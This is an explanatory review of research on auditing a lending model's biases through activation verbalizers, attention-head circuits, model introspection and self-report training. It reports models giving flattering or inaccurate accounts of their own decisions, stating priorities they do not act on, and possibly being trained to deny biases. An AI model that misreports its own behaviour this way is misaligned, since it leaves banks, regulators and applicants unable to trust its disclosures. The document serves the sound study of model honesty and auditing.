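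In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) first checked the tests that earlier researchers had used to show that the tools work. The tests were factual questions, such as what a country's currency is. With Llama 3.1 8B, a tool called LIT got 64% right on average and another called Patchscopes got 38%. A copy of the same model given only the original text, without activations, also got 64%. So good scores on these questions can't show that a tool reveals anything beyond the prompt.

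The researchers then invented people with invented home countries, foods and games, and trained the target model on their biographies. The verbalizer had never seen these facts, so it could only get them from the activations. Both tools scored zero on all six types of question.

In another version, which matters more for bias, the invented people had real countries and foods that people associate with their names, and LIT identified the country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the details among the names and trained a new target model on the result, the figure fell to 3%. The verbalizer's answers matched the original, stereotyped details better than the ones the target model had learned. If a bank used such a tool to ask what its lending model infers about an applicant called Mohammed, it could easily mistake the verbalizer's stereotype for the lending model's.

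Training the verbalizer on the same invented facts improved its scores, but it then reported those facts even about a target model that had never learned them. Li and colleagues tested models with about 8 billion parameters, mostly on simple questions, and larger or newer verbalizers may do better. Before relying on a verbalizer, an auditor should give it the text alone and see whether its answer changes. Even if the answer changes, the auditor needs a causal intervention to show that the lending model uses what the verbalizer describes.

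### Several biases with one mechanism

If different biases had a common cause inside the model, one internal test might detect many of them. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, found a common cause for biases produced by planted hints. They asked multiple-choice questions and added one of four hints toward a wrong option: a user's suggestion, a fake earlier answer by the model, an irrelevant fact about the option, or a worked example with the wrong answer.

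They traced the effect to attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They ran the model with the cue but replaced the output of a few heads with what those heads produce without the cue. If the model returns to the correct answer, the cue was probably acting through those heads. In three models, replacing eight heads reversed between 69% and 92% of the switches to the wrong answer, pooled across the four cues. Replacing eight random heads reversed at most 8%.

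The heads also affected responses to cues that were not used to find them. Gupta and colleagues tested this in two models by leaving one type of cue out of the search, and the chosen heads still reversed between 60% and 98% of the switches that cue caused. The effect was spread over more heads in a larger model, Qwen 2.5 14B. The mechanism played only a modest part when models wrote free-form answers.

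None of the cues involved race, gender or religion, which may well affect a decision through other parts of the network. So a vendor that has made its model resistant to suggestion can't claim on that basis to have removed a religious bias.

In the experiments, one test format concealed a bias. Before being trained as assistants, most of the models already followed cues in plain text. They seemed not to in chat format, largely because they rarely answered correctly there and so had few correct answers to abandon. Training one of them on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a cue, was enough to make it follow cues in chat format too.

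### Whether an unused association needs disclosing

Suppose a developer finds that a lending model's internal estimate of competence is lower for Hindu applicants, but careful paired tests find no effect on approvals. Bias here means a shift in decisions, so the model has no bias on this task. Fuentes and Mueller use a broader definition, under which a model is biased if race, gender or income affects its internal reasoning about what a person can do.

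There are good reasons not to publish the internal difference as a bias. Nobody knows what a gap of 0.2 in an expertise score means for a loan, so an applicant or regulator couldn't use the figure. Later layers may also cancel the difference out. And a model has to represent some stereotypes to recognise them, so a duty to disclose every association would produce a very long list from which readers would learn little about how the model treats anyone.

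The case for disclosing a hidden bias is that "no effect on approvals" covers only the prompts and model version tested. Banks often change their prompts, and some retrain models on their own files. Fuentes and Mueller point out that unusual prompts and further training can bring back behaviour that earlier training had suppressed. They suggest that the same could happen with hidden biases, though they didn't test this. The cue-following result makes the worry more plausible, because a small amount of unrelated training made a bias appear in a format where it had barely been visible.

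It is probably better to tell the bank, but not the applicants, about an association that hasn't affected any decision. Applicants can't act on it and might reasonably take it to mean that the bank discriminates. The bank can test that attribute with indirect hints and repeat the test whenever the model or the prompt changes. If approvals then shift, the bank has an effect size in percentage points to disclose.

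## Asking a model to report its own biases

A bank that can't inspect its model's activations can still ask the model whether religion affects its loan decisions. Models that haven't been trained to describe themselves answer such questions readily. But the best recent evidence suggests that their answers mostly describe how AI systems in general behave, and make that behavior sound somewhat better than it is.

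### What an accurate answer requires

Several conditions have to hold at once, and most of them leave a recognisable trace when they fail:

| What the report needs | How its absence shows |
|---|---|
| A stable bias to report | The measured effect changes direction with the wording or between runs, so no single answer could be right. |
| Access to the bias | Another model predicts the effect just as well, or the same model does when the question is about AI systems in general. |
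| Words for it | The model reports influences with common names, such as income, but misses equally strong ones that have no name. |
| No reward for hiding it | The errors flatter the model. It reports respectable factors accurately and understates embarrassing ones. |
| A calibrated scale | The factors are in the right order but the sizes are wrong, or two ways of asking for the size give different numbers. |
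| An outside check | Nothing shows. A wrong answer reads as well as a right one. |

A model that flatly denies that religion matters may have no access to the bias, or its training may have rewarded such denials. A bank can often tell which explanation is right by asking the model about effects that are less awkward to admit, such as a preference for the first-listed candidate. If the model fails to report those too, it probably lacks access to its biases.

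### Models without training in self-report

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) measured models on nine behavioural tests for tendencies such as giving in when a user pushes back. The researchers recorded how often each model showed each behaviour under different conditions and asked it to predict those rates. The correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.04, close to zero. Showing the model the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24.

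Even the 0.24 doesn't seem to reflect self-knowledge. When the researchers asked the model the same question about "capable AI agents in general", its answers predicted its own behaviour about as well (0.28). Other models' answers about themselves also predicted its behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. So the models fail Nisbett and Wilson's test, which requires self-reports to be more accurate than an outside observer's predictions. The most capable models did no better on this comparison.

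The general theory may be good enough for some purposes, since AI systems resemble one another. But a bank wants to know about its own model, and the theory is least useful where models differ. In earlier tests, some models favoured women when assessing candidates and some didn't, so a description of the typical AI system can't be right about all of them.

### The test for privileged access

A better way to look for self-knowledge is to give an outsider every advantage and see whether the model still does better. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, introduced the version of this test that most later work uses:

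1. Record how a model, M1, responds to many prompts.
2. Fine-tune M1 to answer questions about those responses, such as "Would your output be an odd or even number?"
3. Fine-tune a different model, M2, on the same questions and answers about M1.
4. Ask both to predict M1's responses on kinds of prompt that neither saw in training.

Both models have learned from the same record of M1's behaviour. If M1 still predicts its own behaviour better than the other model does, it is probably using information that the record doesn't contain.

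After fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own responses correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's responses correctly only 31.8% of the time. In the reverse test, GPT-4o was right about its own responses 49.4% of the time, and Llama was right about them 36.6% of the time. Testing in both directions matters because one model could otherwise win just by being the better predictor. More training data wouldn't have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama hardly improved after 10,000 examples. Before fine-tuning, models did little better than always guessing the most common response.

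Binder and colleagues suggest that the model runs part of the calculation it would use to answer the prompt, then reports a property of the result. This would explain why the advantage appeared with answers of a word or two, and why models failed to predict the length of a longer answer or the sentiment of a film review they would write. A loan decision that follows three paragraphs of reasoning is more like the film review, so models may fail to predict it too.

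Their negative result most relevant to bias came from asking Llama to predict whether a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would change its answer. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, was right 76.5% of the time, so Llama had no advantage over an outsider on this task. The question has the same form as "Would the sentence about religion change your decision?"

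*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found the same with two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect its own answers and the other model's. Each model's predictions about itself were no more accurate than the other model's predictions about it. The paper adds that results with hints are mixed, because Li and colleagues (2026) did find an advantage for the model itself in that setting.

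Even without fine-tuning, models predicted their own behaviour slightly better on average than other models did (p = 0.021) in *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026). The four tasks included predicting a particular word of their own answer and which side of an ethical dilemma they would choose after reasoning. This comparison is weaker than the one with trained outsiders, because the other models hadn't been trained on the target's behaviour. A model asked about any system may also lean towards predicting what it would do itself, which would give it an advantage on its own behaviour because that prediction is often wrong for other models.

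Doing well at one task also didn't mean a model did well at the others. Llama 3.3 70B was best at predicting its own words (60.4%) but scored only 42.2% at recognising which of several similar questions had produced an answer. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 60.7% on that task. A vendor therefore can't show that a model knows its biases by showing that it can predict its next few words.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence for privileged access mixed, which seems fair. It cites work by Song and colleagues in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgements matched the probabilities it assigned to the sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict their own behaviour better than others do, but attributes this to the concepts a model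 has learned and can draw on, not to any awareness of how it reached a decision. It also cites a test by Laine and colleagues that comes close to asking models to report a factor in their decisions. Models had to predict which of two equally applicable rules they would follow, and all did only marginally better than chance.

### Tendencies that training put there

Models have done better at describing tendencies that someone deliberately trained into them. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour that never described it, and the models could still describe the behaviour when asked about themselves. According to *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), the behaviours were making risky economic choices, writing insecure code and playing Make Me Say, a game in which one player tries to get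 the other to say a secret word.

This is encouraging, because nobody describes a lending bias to a model in training either. But the conditions were unusually favourable. Fine-tuning on one consistent behaviour produces a strong, simple tendency, whereas a 3.7-point effect of religion is weak and probably has many sources. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions* also found that a rank-1 adapter, about the smallest change fine-tuning can make to a network, was enough to produce the effect. Such a simple change might just push everything the model writes towards risk, including its descriptions of itself.

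In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned two models to make choices using randomly assigned weights for different attributes. The weights the models reported correlated at .54 and .50 with the weights behind their choices. Models without the fine-tuning couldn't guess the weights, so common sense doesn't explain the result. But *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises a related doubt about the experiment. The fine-tuning may have stored a fact such as "I care about price", which the models later retrieved without examining how they decide.

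A model that describes its biases from stored facts about itself is as useful to a bank as one that introspects, until its behaviour changes. If the bank rewrites the model's instructions, its decisions may shift while the stored description stays the same. Binder and colleagues found some evidence against this concern. They trained GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, then fine-tuned it to imitate another model's answers. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%, though it had received no further training in predicting itself. Still, predictions that are right 35.4% of the time are far too unreliable for a bank to publish.

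### What a model can put into words

A factor can influence a model's output even when the model can't report it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of a model's activations that the model can report. For each word in the vocabulary, they averaged over a thousand texts to find the pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. These patterns accounted for only 6–7% of the variance in a typical concept's representation.

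Verbal reports depended mostly on that small part. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of, say, a sport and then name it. When they replaced the reportable part of one concept with that of another, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped the other 93% or so at the same strength, this happened in 5% of trials.

They also gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced the reportable pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked what language a passage was in, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue it. Its report and its behaviour both depended on the language of the passage, but the model accessed that information in different ways.

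In another test, the model broke lines of text at the right width, though the width didn't appear as a number in the reportable part. When the researchers asked how long a line was, the number appeared there and the model answered correctly. So asking a model about information it uses can make that information reportable.

Social bias could plausibly work like this, though that is a guess. A lending model can report that an applicant is Hindu, but it may be unable to report that the word "Hindu" made it assess the debt ratio more favorably. If asked, it would have to construct an answer from whatever it can put into words.

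### Stated and revealed priorities

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people describe, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from their choices. Several researchers compared the two in language models in 2026 and found that how well they matched depended on the model, the decision and the format of the question.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two options with four attributes each, such as drugs that differed in efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients could stick to them. Each model named its choice and the attribute that mattered most. The researchers estimated each attribute's weight from 400 earlier problems, as in the factorial experiments on hiring, and used the weights to work out which attribute had contributed most to each new choice.

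The weights predicted 80.4% of the choices, but the model named the attribute with the largest contribution in only 61.0% of cases. This rate ranged from 36.8% for GPT-5-nano choosing software to 85.2% for GPT-5-mini choosing policies. It rose with reasoning in three of the four model families.

The 61.0% match rate probably understates how accurately the models report their reasons. When the weights predict the wrong choice, the attribute they pick out favours the option the model rejected, so a model that names a reason for its actual choice can't match it. If all of those cases are mismatches, the match rate in the remaining 80.4% is 61.0/80.4, or about 76%. In many of the other mismatches, two attributes were nearly tied. Where the leading attribute was furthest ahead, the models named a different one only 11.0% of the time.

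But the mismatches still matter, because the model's explanation was a worse guide than the weights to what would change its choice. In 314 of the mismatches, Freedman and Toni removed one attribute at a time and ran the choice again. Removing the attribute indicated by the weights changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the one named in the explanation.

#### One decision or a general tendency

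The models in that experiment explained single decisions. A bank that publishes an effect size needs a report about a general tendency, and a model can be right about a single decision but wrong about its general tendency, or the reverse. A tester checks a report about one decision by changing the attribute in that file and rerunning it many times. The tester checks a report about a tendency by comparing it with the effect size over many files.

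Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, separately, for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The researchers used these answers to estimate how heavily each model weighed a missed illness against a false alarm. They also asked the models to state this weighting, either for the condition in general or given one patient's details.

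If a missed illness is r times as bad as a false alarm, and deferring isn't an option, the best policy is to diagnose whenever the probability of illness exceeds 1/(1 + r). For example, a model that states a ratio of 10 should diagnose above about 9%, but if it acts on a ratio of 3, it will diagnose only above 25%. A doctor who trusts the stated ratio will wrongly expect a diagnosis for every patient between those two thresholds. These ratios are hypothetical, but all the models stated a higher ratio than they acted on.

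The table gives the share of each model's decisions that matched the costs it stated and the costs that Yamin and colleagues estimated from its behaviour:

| Model | Stated in general | Stated for one patient | Estimated from decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
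| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

Asking about a specific patient helped two models a little and made DeepSeek-R1 worse. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's stated costs matched fewer of its decisions than a random pick from the three options. The estimated costs had an advantage because they came from the model's decisions. Some models deferred so often that almost any description including this habit would score well. Llama's own account did nearly as well as the estimate, but mainly because no set of costs described its decisions well.

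#### How the format changes the answer

The wording of a question can affect whether a model appears to know its own biases. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas where those values conflicted. It ranked the values once by the models' statements and once by their choices, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

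When models had to pick a side in both tasks, the correlation for Llama 3.1 405B was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract comparisons, because the ranking then left out weak preferences that appeared only when the model had to choose. When models could also avoid choosing in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because they avoided so many dilemmas that too few choices remained for a reliable ranking.

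When a bank asks a model about a bias, it should therefore let the model answer "no effect" or "can't tell", and report how often the model does so. When testing the model's decisions, it should offer the same options the model has in real use. Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own stated rankings as instructions. This didn't reliably make the models' choices match their rankings, and it made the match worse for the Claude models.

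### Right order, wrong size

Some of these studies score self-reports by correlation, which is the wrong measure for a disclosure. Suppose three factors change a model's approval rate by 40, 20 and −10 percentage points, and two versions of the model report them differently:

| Factor | Measured effect | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent job | +40 | +20 | +55 |
| Formal tone | +20 | +10 | +35 |
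| Foreign surname | −10 | −5 | +5 |

Both reports have a correlation of 1 with the measured effects, but Report A understates every bias by half. If the bank had set a limit of 8 points on the surname effect, the model would pass based on Report A but fail based on the measurements. Report B adds 15 points to every effect, which turns a penalty for foreign surnames into an advantage.

The reason is that correlation ignores scale and starting point. If

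reported effect = a + b × measured effect

then the correlation is 1 for any a and any positive b. A calibrated report needs a = 0 and b = 1. When b is stable, a bank can correct the report by dividing by it, but it has to measure some effects to find b, and should check that the same value holds for factors it didn't use.

Correlation also gives little weight to small biases, which are often the objectionable ones. If a fourth factor, religion, had an effect of 3.7 points, and the model reported the other three effects exactly but reported religion's as zero, the correlation would still be 0.997. A vendor should therefore state the error for each protected characteristic separately.

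It is also doubtful that models have a consistent scale. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of someone's tastes and asked what that person would pay for particular flights, apartments and hotel rooms. If a model answers $300 for one flight and $220 for another, it should answer $80 when asked directly how much more the first is worth to that person. The two kinds of question gave persistently different values. Averaging repeated answers removes random variation but not this disagreement. The models were estimating a person's preferences, not their own biases, but a bank that asks for "percentage points" relies on the same ability to use numbers consistently.

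### A sound way to ask

1. Measure the effects with counterfactual pairs before asking anything, and keep the results out of the conversation. Include some effects that are harmless to admit and some attributes that have no effect, so that a model can't score well by confessing to everything.
2. Ask in a new conversation, with the instructions and settings that the bank uses for lending. A model that has just decided a file may defend that decision, and one that has read an attribute may fail to imagine not knowing it.
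3. Specify whether the question is about one application or about all applications of a given kind. For a general tendency, describe the applicants and ask for a direction and a size in percentage points.
4. Ask in several wordings, more than once each. At least one should reach the size by another route, for example by asking how many of 1,000 such applications the model would approve with the sentence on religion, and how many without it. If the difference doesn't match the model's direct answer, its numbers aren't on a usable scale.
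5. Put the same questions to a different model, and ask the original model about AI lending systems in general. If these answers are as accurate, the report contains nothing specific to the model.
6. Compare the answers with the measured effects. Give the share with the right direction, the values of a and b, and the error for each protected characteristic.

A model that reports its biases inaccurately can still be useful, because its answers may include a factor nobody had thought to test. If its reports are accurate, the bank has grounds to rely on them for similar factors until the model or its instructions change. However, measuring those factors is usually easy enough that the bank should do that too.

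## Training a model on measurements of its own behaviour

A developer who has run counterfactual pairs on a model knows how it behaves, even if the model can't describe that behaviour accurately. The developer can then use the measurements as correct answers when training the model to report on itself. This training is useful if the model also becomes accurate about factors that nobody has measured, or stays accurate after its behaviour changes. If the model only learns to repeat the measurements, the training adds little, because the developer could publish them directly.

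### From a measurement to a training example

1. Run the model on an input that contains a cue, such as the sentence on religion, and record its answer.
2. Delete the cue, run the model again and record the new answer.
3. Write a question, such as "How would your decision change without the sentence on religion?" The two records supply the correct answer, for example "It would change to reject" or "It would not change".
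4. Fine-tune the model on thousands of these questions and answers.
5. Test it on new inputs and compare its answers with fresh measurements.

Nobody has to judge which explanation sounds right, because a program writes the answers from the records.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, applied this to multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". They built the set so that deleting the hint changed the answer about half the time, but before training, Qwen3-8B predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases. A fully correct explanation had to say whether the answer would change and what it would be without the hint. Training raised Qwen's rate of fully correct explanations from 8.9% to 83.4%. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same records of Qwen's behaviour, reached only 58.1%. Qwen therefore had an advantage over another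 model in explaining its own behaviour, which the models in Binder and colleagues' test with hints did not.

The researchers also trained models to explain their internal computations. In one task, models had to predict how replacing some of a model's activations would change its output. Qwen again predicted its own results better than Llama predicted Qwen's (64.0% against 54.1%). In another, models received a pattern of activations from Llama 3.1 8B and had to describe the kind of text that produces it, such as names of cities. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 out of 100 on its own patterns. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 64 or 74, depending on how the researchers converted the activations to fit it. But the older Llama 3 8B scored 77, so the advantage seems to come from having similar internals, which a closely related model can also have.

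### Reporting how much each factor weighs

A disclosure should state how large a bias is, which a yes-or-no answer about one cue doesn't do. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) therefore had models report numbers. They created 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth choosing a condominium and Thor choosing a refrigerator. Each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each of five attributes, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. A character always chose the option with the higher weighted total. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character, 5,000 in all, without including the weights in the training data.

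The researchers then had the models make 5,000 new choices and used regression to estimate the weights behind them. The estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had largely worked. In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model to consider a choice and report how heavily it was weighting each attribute, without stating which option it preferred. This kept the models from working out their weights by looking back at their own decisions.

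In a second experiment, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. Each round used only 50 examples. The third experiment used 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not trained into the models, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The researchers asked the models to report the weights they used for these choices, before and after training them on reports about the original characters.

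| Correlation between reported weights and weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained preferences, reported by the original model | .10 | −.01 |
| Trained preferences, after training on choices only | .54 | .50 |
| Trained preferences, after training on reports | .74 | .75 |
| Native preferences, before training on reports | .46 | .40 |
| Native preferences, after training on reports | .71 | .70 |

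The results on native preferences matter most for bias, because no bank deliberately trains a model to favour a religion, but they are also the hardest to interpret. When a model chooses a cereal for Jean Valjean, its native preference weights are its assumptions about what such a person would like, and another model might have guessed them equally well. Plunkett and colleagues compared each model with its version before the training, not with another model trained on the same reports. The training may therefore have improved the models' access to their own preference weights, or just taught them to state common-sense preferences more consistently.

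A correlation of .75 also means the reports account for only about 56% of the variation in the weights. Some of the remaining variation is noise, because the researchers estimated each character's weights from just 50 choices. Reports can correlate highly with the weights and still be poorly calibrated.

The researchers used the weights they had intended as the correct answers in training, not the weights the models ended up using. They did this so that the models couldn't do well just by learning to report how their own common sense had distorted the intended weights. The two sets of weights were so similar that the choice probably made little difference. Training a model to disclose bias, however, requires correct answers that come from measurements of its behaviour. The intended weight of religion in a loan decision is zero, so a lender who trained on intended weights would teach the model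 to report zero whatever it did.

A model can learn to behave in a certain way without learning to report it. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the first experiment on open Qwen3 models of several sizes. All of them learned to make the right choices, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, showed signs of learning to report the new preferences. Early in training, that model's choices already correlated with the intended weights at .82, while its reports correlated with its choices at only .25. Later in training, the two figures were .92 and .83. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, reports ended up negatively correlated with choices, so they tended to reverse the models' actual preferences. A bank that fine-tunes a small model on its own lending decisions therefore can't assume that the model will also learn to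 report its new behaviour accurately.

### When the training changes the behaviour

Fine-tuning a model on explanations also changes how it answers ordinary questions. The answer key then describes the model as it was before training, not the one the bank will use. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the trained copy explained the original model, so this problem didn't arise.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied what happens when a model has to explain its current self. They trained Qwen3-8B to reduce this loss, averaged over the training examples:

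loss = −log P(correct explanation) + λ × KL(original answers ‖ current answers)

The first term is large when the model gives the correct explanation a low probability. The second term penalises the model for answering ordinary questions differently from before, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The weight of this penalty, λ, was 1 in the main experiments.

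They used three datasets, with a separate model for each:

- Hint-MMLU has 14,042 multiple-choice questions with a hint as the cue. The model has to predict its answer without the hint.
- AITA has 24,966 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The cue is an instruction that presents the story as a post by someone else, which can make the model less inclined to flatter.
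- The refusal dataset mixes 14,624 harmless requests with 8,812 harmful ones. The cue describes the user's role, such as an assistant in an after-school programme, and the model has to predict whether it would still refuse or comply without that description.

Even with the penalty, some behaviour changed. On the hint questions, the trained model gave the same pair of answers as the original, with and without the hint, about 86% of the time. In some of the other cases, the old and new behaviour needed different explanations. For example, the original model might have answered A with the hint and B without it, while the trained model answered B both times. The answer key still described a change from A to B. In such cases, the explanations matched the model's current behaviour 79% of the time on the hint questions, 82% on the Reddit stories and 63% on refusals. Guo and colleagues call this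 introspective coupling, and it is surprising because every training example described the old behaviour.

A control experiment tested whether the new behaviour was simply easier to explain. A fresh copy of the original Qwen, trained on the new model's behaviour, explained that behaviour correctly 78.5% of the time, compared with about 88% for the new model.

#### Why the effect reverses without the penalty

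Without the penalty, the trained model's explanations matched the original model's behaviour better than its own. Its answers also drifted much further, and only about 54% of the pairs still matched.

A model can learn to give the training answers, which record the original model's behaviour, in two ways. It can base its explanation on whatever produces its own behaviour, or it can separately learn what the original model would have done. While most of its behaviour still matches the original model's, its own behaviour predicts the training answers well. Once it has drifted so far that its predictions would differ from those answers almost half the time, training favours learning the original model's behaviour separately.

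To test this, Guo and colleagues rewrote the answer key at every training step so that a chosen share of it agreed with the model's current behaviour. The model's explanations matched its current behaviour when that share was 70% or more. At 60% or less, they became inaccurate about both its old and current behaviour. The model's answers had drifted about equally far from the original model's in all these runs, so the difference in accuracy came from how much of the answer key agreed with current behaviour.

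Other results fit this account less well. Training with larger steps made behaviour drift further, yet the explanations favoured current behaviour even more strongly. Fine-tuning limited to small changes to the network didn't produce the effect, although behaviour drifted less. Training on an answer key from Llama, which agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of examples, still produced explanations that followed Qwen's current behaviour, though their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. The researchers say their account is incomplete, and a developer shouldn't treat 70% as a general threshold.

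#### Evidence from inside the model

The explanations could match current behaviour because the model produces both from the same internal computation. Guo and colleagues tested this with activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another. They took two questions with the same hint, where removing the hint changed the model's answer to one but not the other. They copied activations between them at one layer and one word fragment at a time, then measured

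shift = (score after copying − receiving question's score) / (source question's score − receiving question's score)

A shift of 0 means the copy had no effect, and a shift of 1 means it fully reproduced the source question's result. The researchers calculated one shift for the model's answer and another for its explanation. Across all positions, the two shifts correlated at .89 in the model trained with the penalty, .53 in the model trained without it, and .20 in the original model. The positions that affect the answer therefore also affect the explanation, and training with the penalty made this connection much stronger.

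This result concerns the model's answer when the hint is present. An explanation also has to predict the answer without the hint, and the connection to that answer was weaker and appeared in only one direction of copying. The experiment is good evidence that the explanation shares some of the computation behind the decision, but weaker evidence that the model internally works out what it would do without the hint.

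#### Behaviour learned later

A bank may retrain its lending model several times a year, and making a new answer key each time would be expensive. In one encouraging test, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen on explanations for ordinary hint questions while also teaching it answers to nonsense questions about imaginary sciences. The training included no explanations for the nonsense questions, but Qwen correctly explained its answers to them 90.5% of the time, and its answers to new nonsense questions 79.8% of the time.

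The researchers also mixed explanation training with conversations written in a warmer tone, which tend to make models agree with users more. When this changed how the model responded to hints, its explanations changed to match. These tests show that a model's reports about hints can track changes in the hints' effect, but they all used the same kind of cue as the training. Nobody tested whether the model could report the effect of a new kind of cue. One model, trained on refusals and general web text, lost about 5 points on a test of school mathematics and nearly 7 on a test of truthfulness.

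### A correct report that doesn't depend on the bias

Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, use the term "causal bypassing" for cases where a model reports its internal state correctly but that state did not cause the report. For example, fine-tuning that makes a model prefer risky choices may also store the fact "I am risk-seeking" separately from the preference. Similarly, a hint in a prompt can change a model's answer and separately cause the model to mention the hint.

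Both papers acknowledge that this objection could apply to Plunkett's own experiments. The coupling results are harder to explain this way, because the model's explanations differed from the record it had trained on. Still, training changed the model's behaviour and its reports at the same time, so the changed behaviour may not have caused the changed reports.

A cleaner test would alter only the internal state. This is almost impossible for something as diffuse as a preference for one religion, but it can be done for a single neuron. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models to report low-level signals such as the activation of a particular neuron at a particular word. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports closely tracked the natural values. But when the researchers replaced the activation with a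 random value and left the text unchanged, reports of signals in later layers, away from the end of the text, bore almost no relation to the new values. The models had been inferring the activation from the text, which usually predicts it well.

Their remedy was to make the same replacements during training:

loss = w × (error on natural values) + (1 − w) × (error on replaced values) + β × (change in ordinary behaviour)

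The weight w balances the two kinds of error, and β limits how much the model's other behaviour can change. Guessing from the text no longer works, because the text contains no information about the replaced value. Models trained this way reported replaced values much more accurately, and they reported natural values about as well as before. They also did better on unfamiliar material, such as text in Bengali after training in English.

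Tang and colleagues found no transfer to neurons or layers left out of the training, so the training has to include examples of every signal that a developer wants the model to report. This is a serious limitation for discovering unknown biases. However, a bias probably involves many parts of the network, unlike a single neuron, so the failure may not carry over to biases.

An intervention can also change a model's report without the model detecting it. In earlier experiments, researchers added a concept to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, found that in Llama 3.1 8B this made the model more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions too, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. The increases for the two kinds of question correlated at .999. They therefore asked the model which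 of ten sentences they had altered, so that a tendency to say "yes" couldn't help. Training raised average accuracy from 9.6%, about the level of chance, to 60.6% in a model with a billion parameters, but only from 16.8% to 28.3% in the 8-billion-parameter model. Training a lending model to admit bias could also make it more likely to say "yes" whatever the question, which is another reason to ask about attributes that have no effect on its decisions.

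A developer may be able to check whether a model's report depends on its decision process by examining the model's internals. Atkinson and colleagues built 32 pairs of models that made similar choices, one an accurate reporter and the other inaccurate. They estimated how much each component of the trained preferences contributed to the choices and to the reports. The similarity between the two patterns averaged .34 in the accurate reporters and .08 in the inaccurate ones. In the accurate reporters, choosing and reporting both relied most on the same layer. The test doesn't require anyone to read the reports, but the gap is an average over models with very different accuracy, and the test doesn't yet provide a threshold for judging an individual lending model.

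### What reports about race and gender would need

The models in these experiments reported preferences about products, the effects of hints and user roles, or the state of their own activations. None of the experiments tested whether a model could report the effect of race or gender on its decisions. Tang and colleagues mention loan applications only as a possible future use.

The basic recipe is likely to fail on a small bias. In the invented loan example, the decision differed in about 14% of the religion pairs, so a model that always answered "My decision would not change" would be right about 86% of the time without learning anything about religion. Guo and colleagues warn that the training signal disappears when behaviour rarely changes. In their own refusal data, removing the user's role so rarely turned an answer into a refusal that the model never learned to predict those cases.

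A model trained on equal numbers of changed and unchanged decisions, as Li and colleagues did, would report too many changes in real use. Suppose it is right about 87% of the changed decisions and 87% of the unchanged ones. Among 1,000 ordinary pairs, 140 of them changed, it would correctly report 122 changes but also report 112 that didn't happen, so nearly half of the changes it reported would be false. Many of the real changes would also be random, with no cause for the model to report.

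Numerical reports like those in Plunkett's experiments work better for a small bias, because the correct answer can be an average over many files. But they need far more measurement. With 2,500 pairs, the standard error of the effect was about 0.75 points, which is precise enough to teach a model the difference between 0 and 3.7 points. Measuring 50 factors that precisely would take 250,000 decisions.

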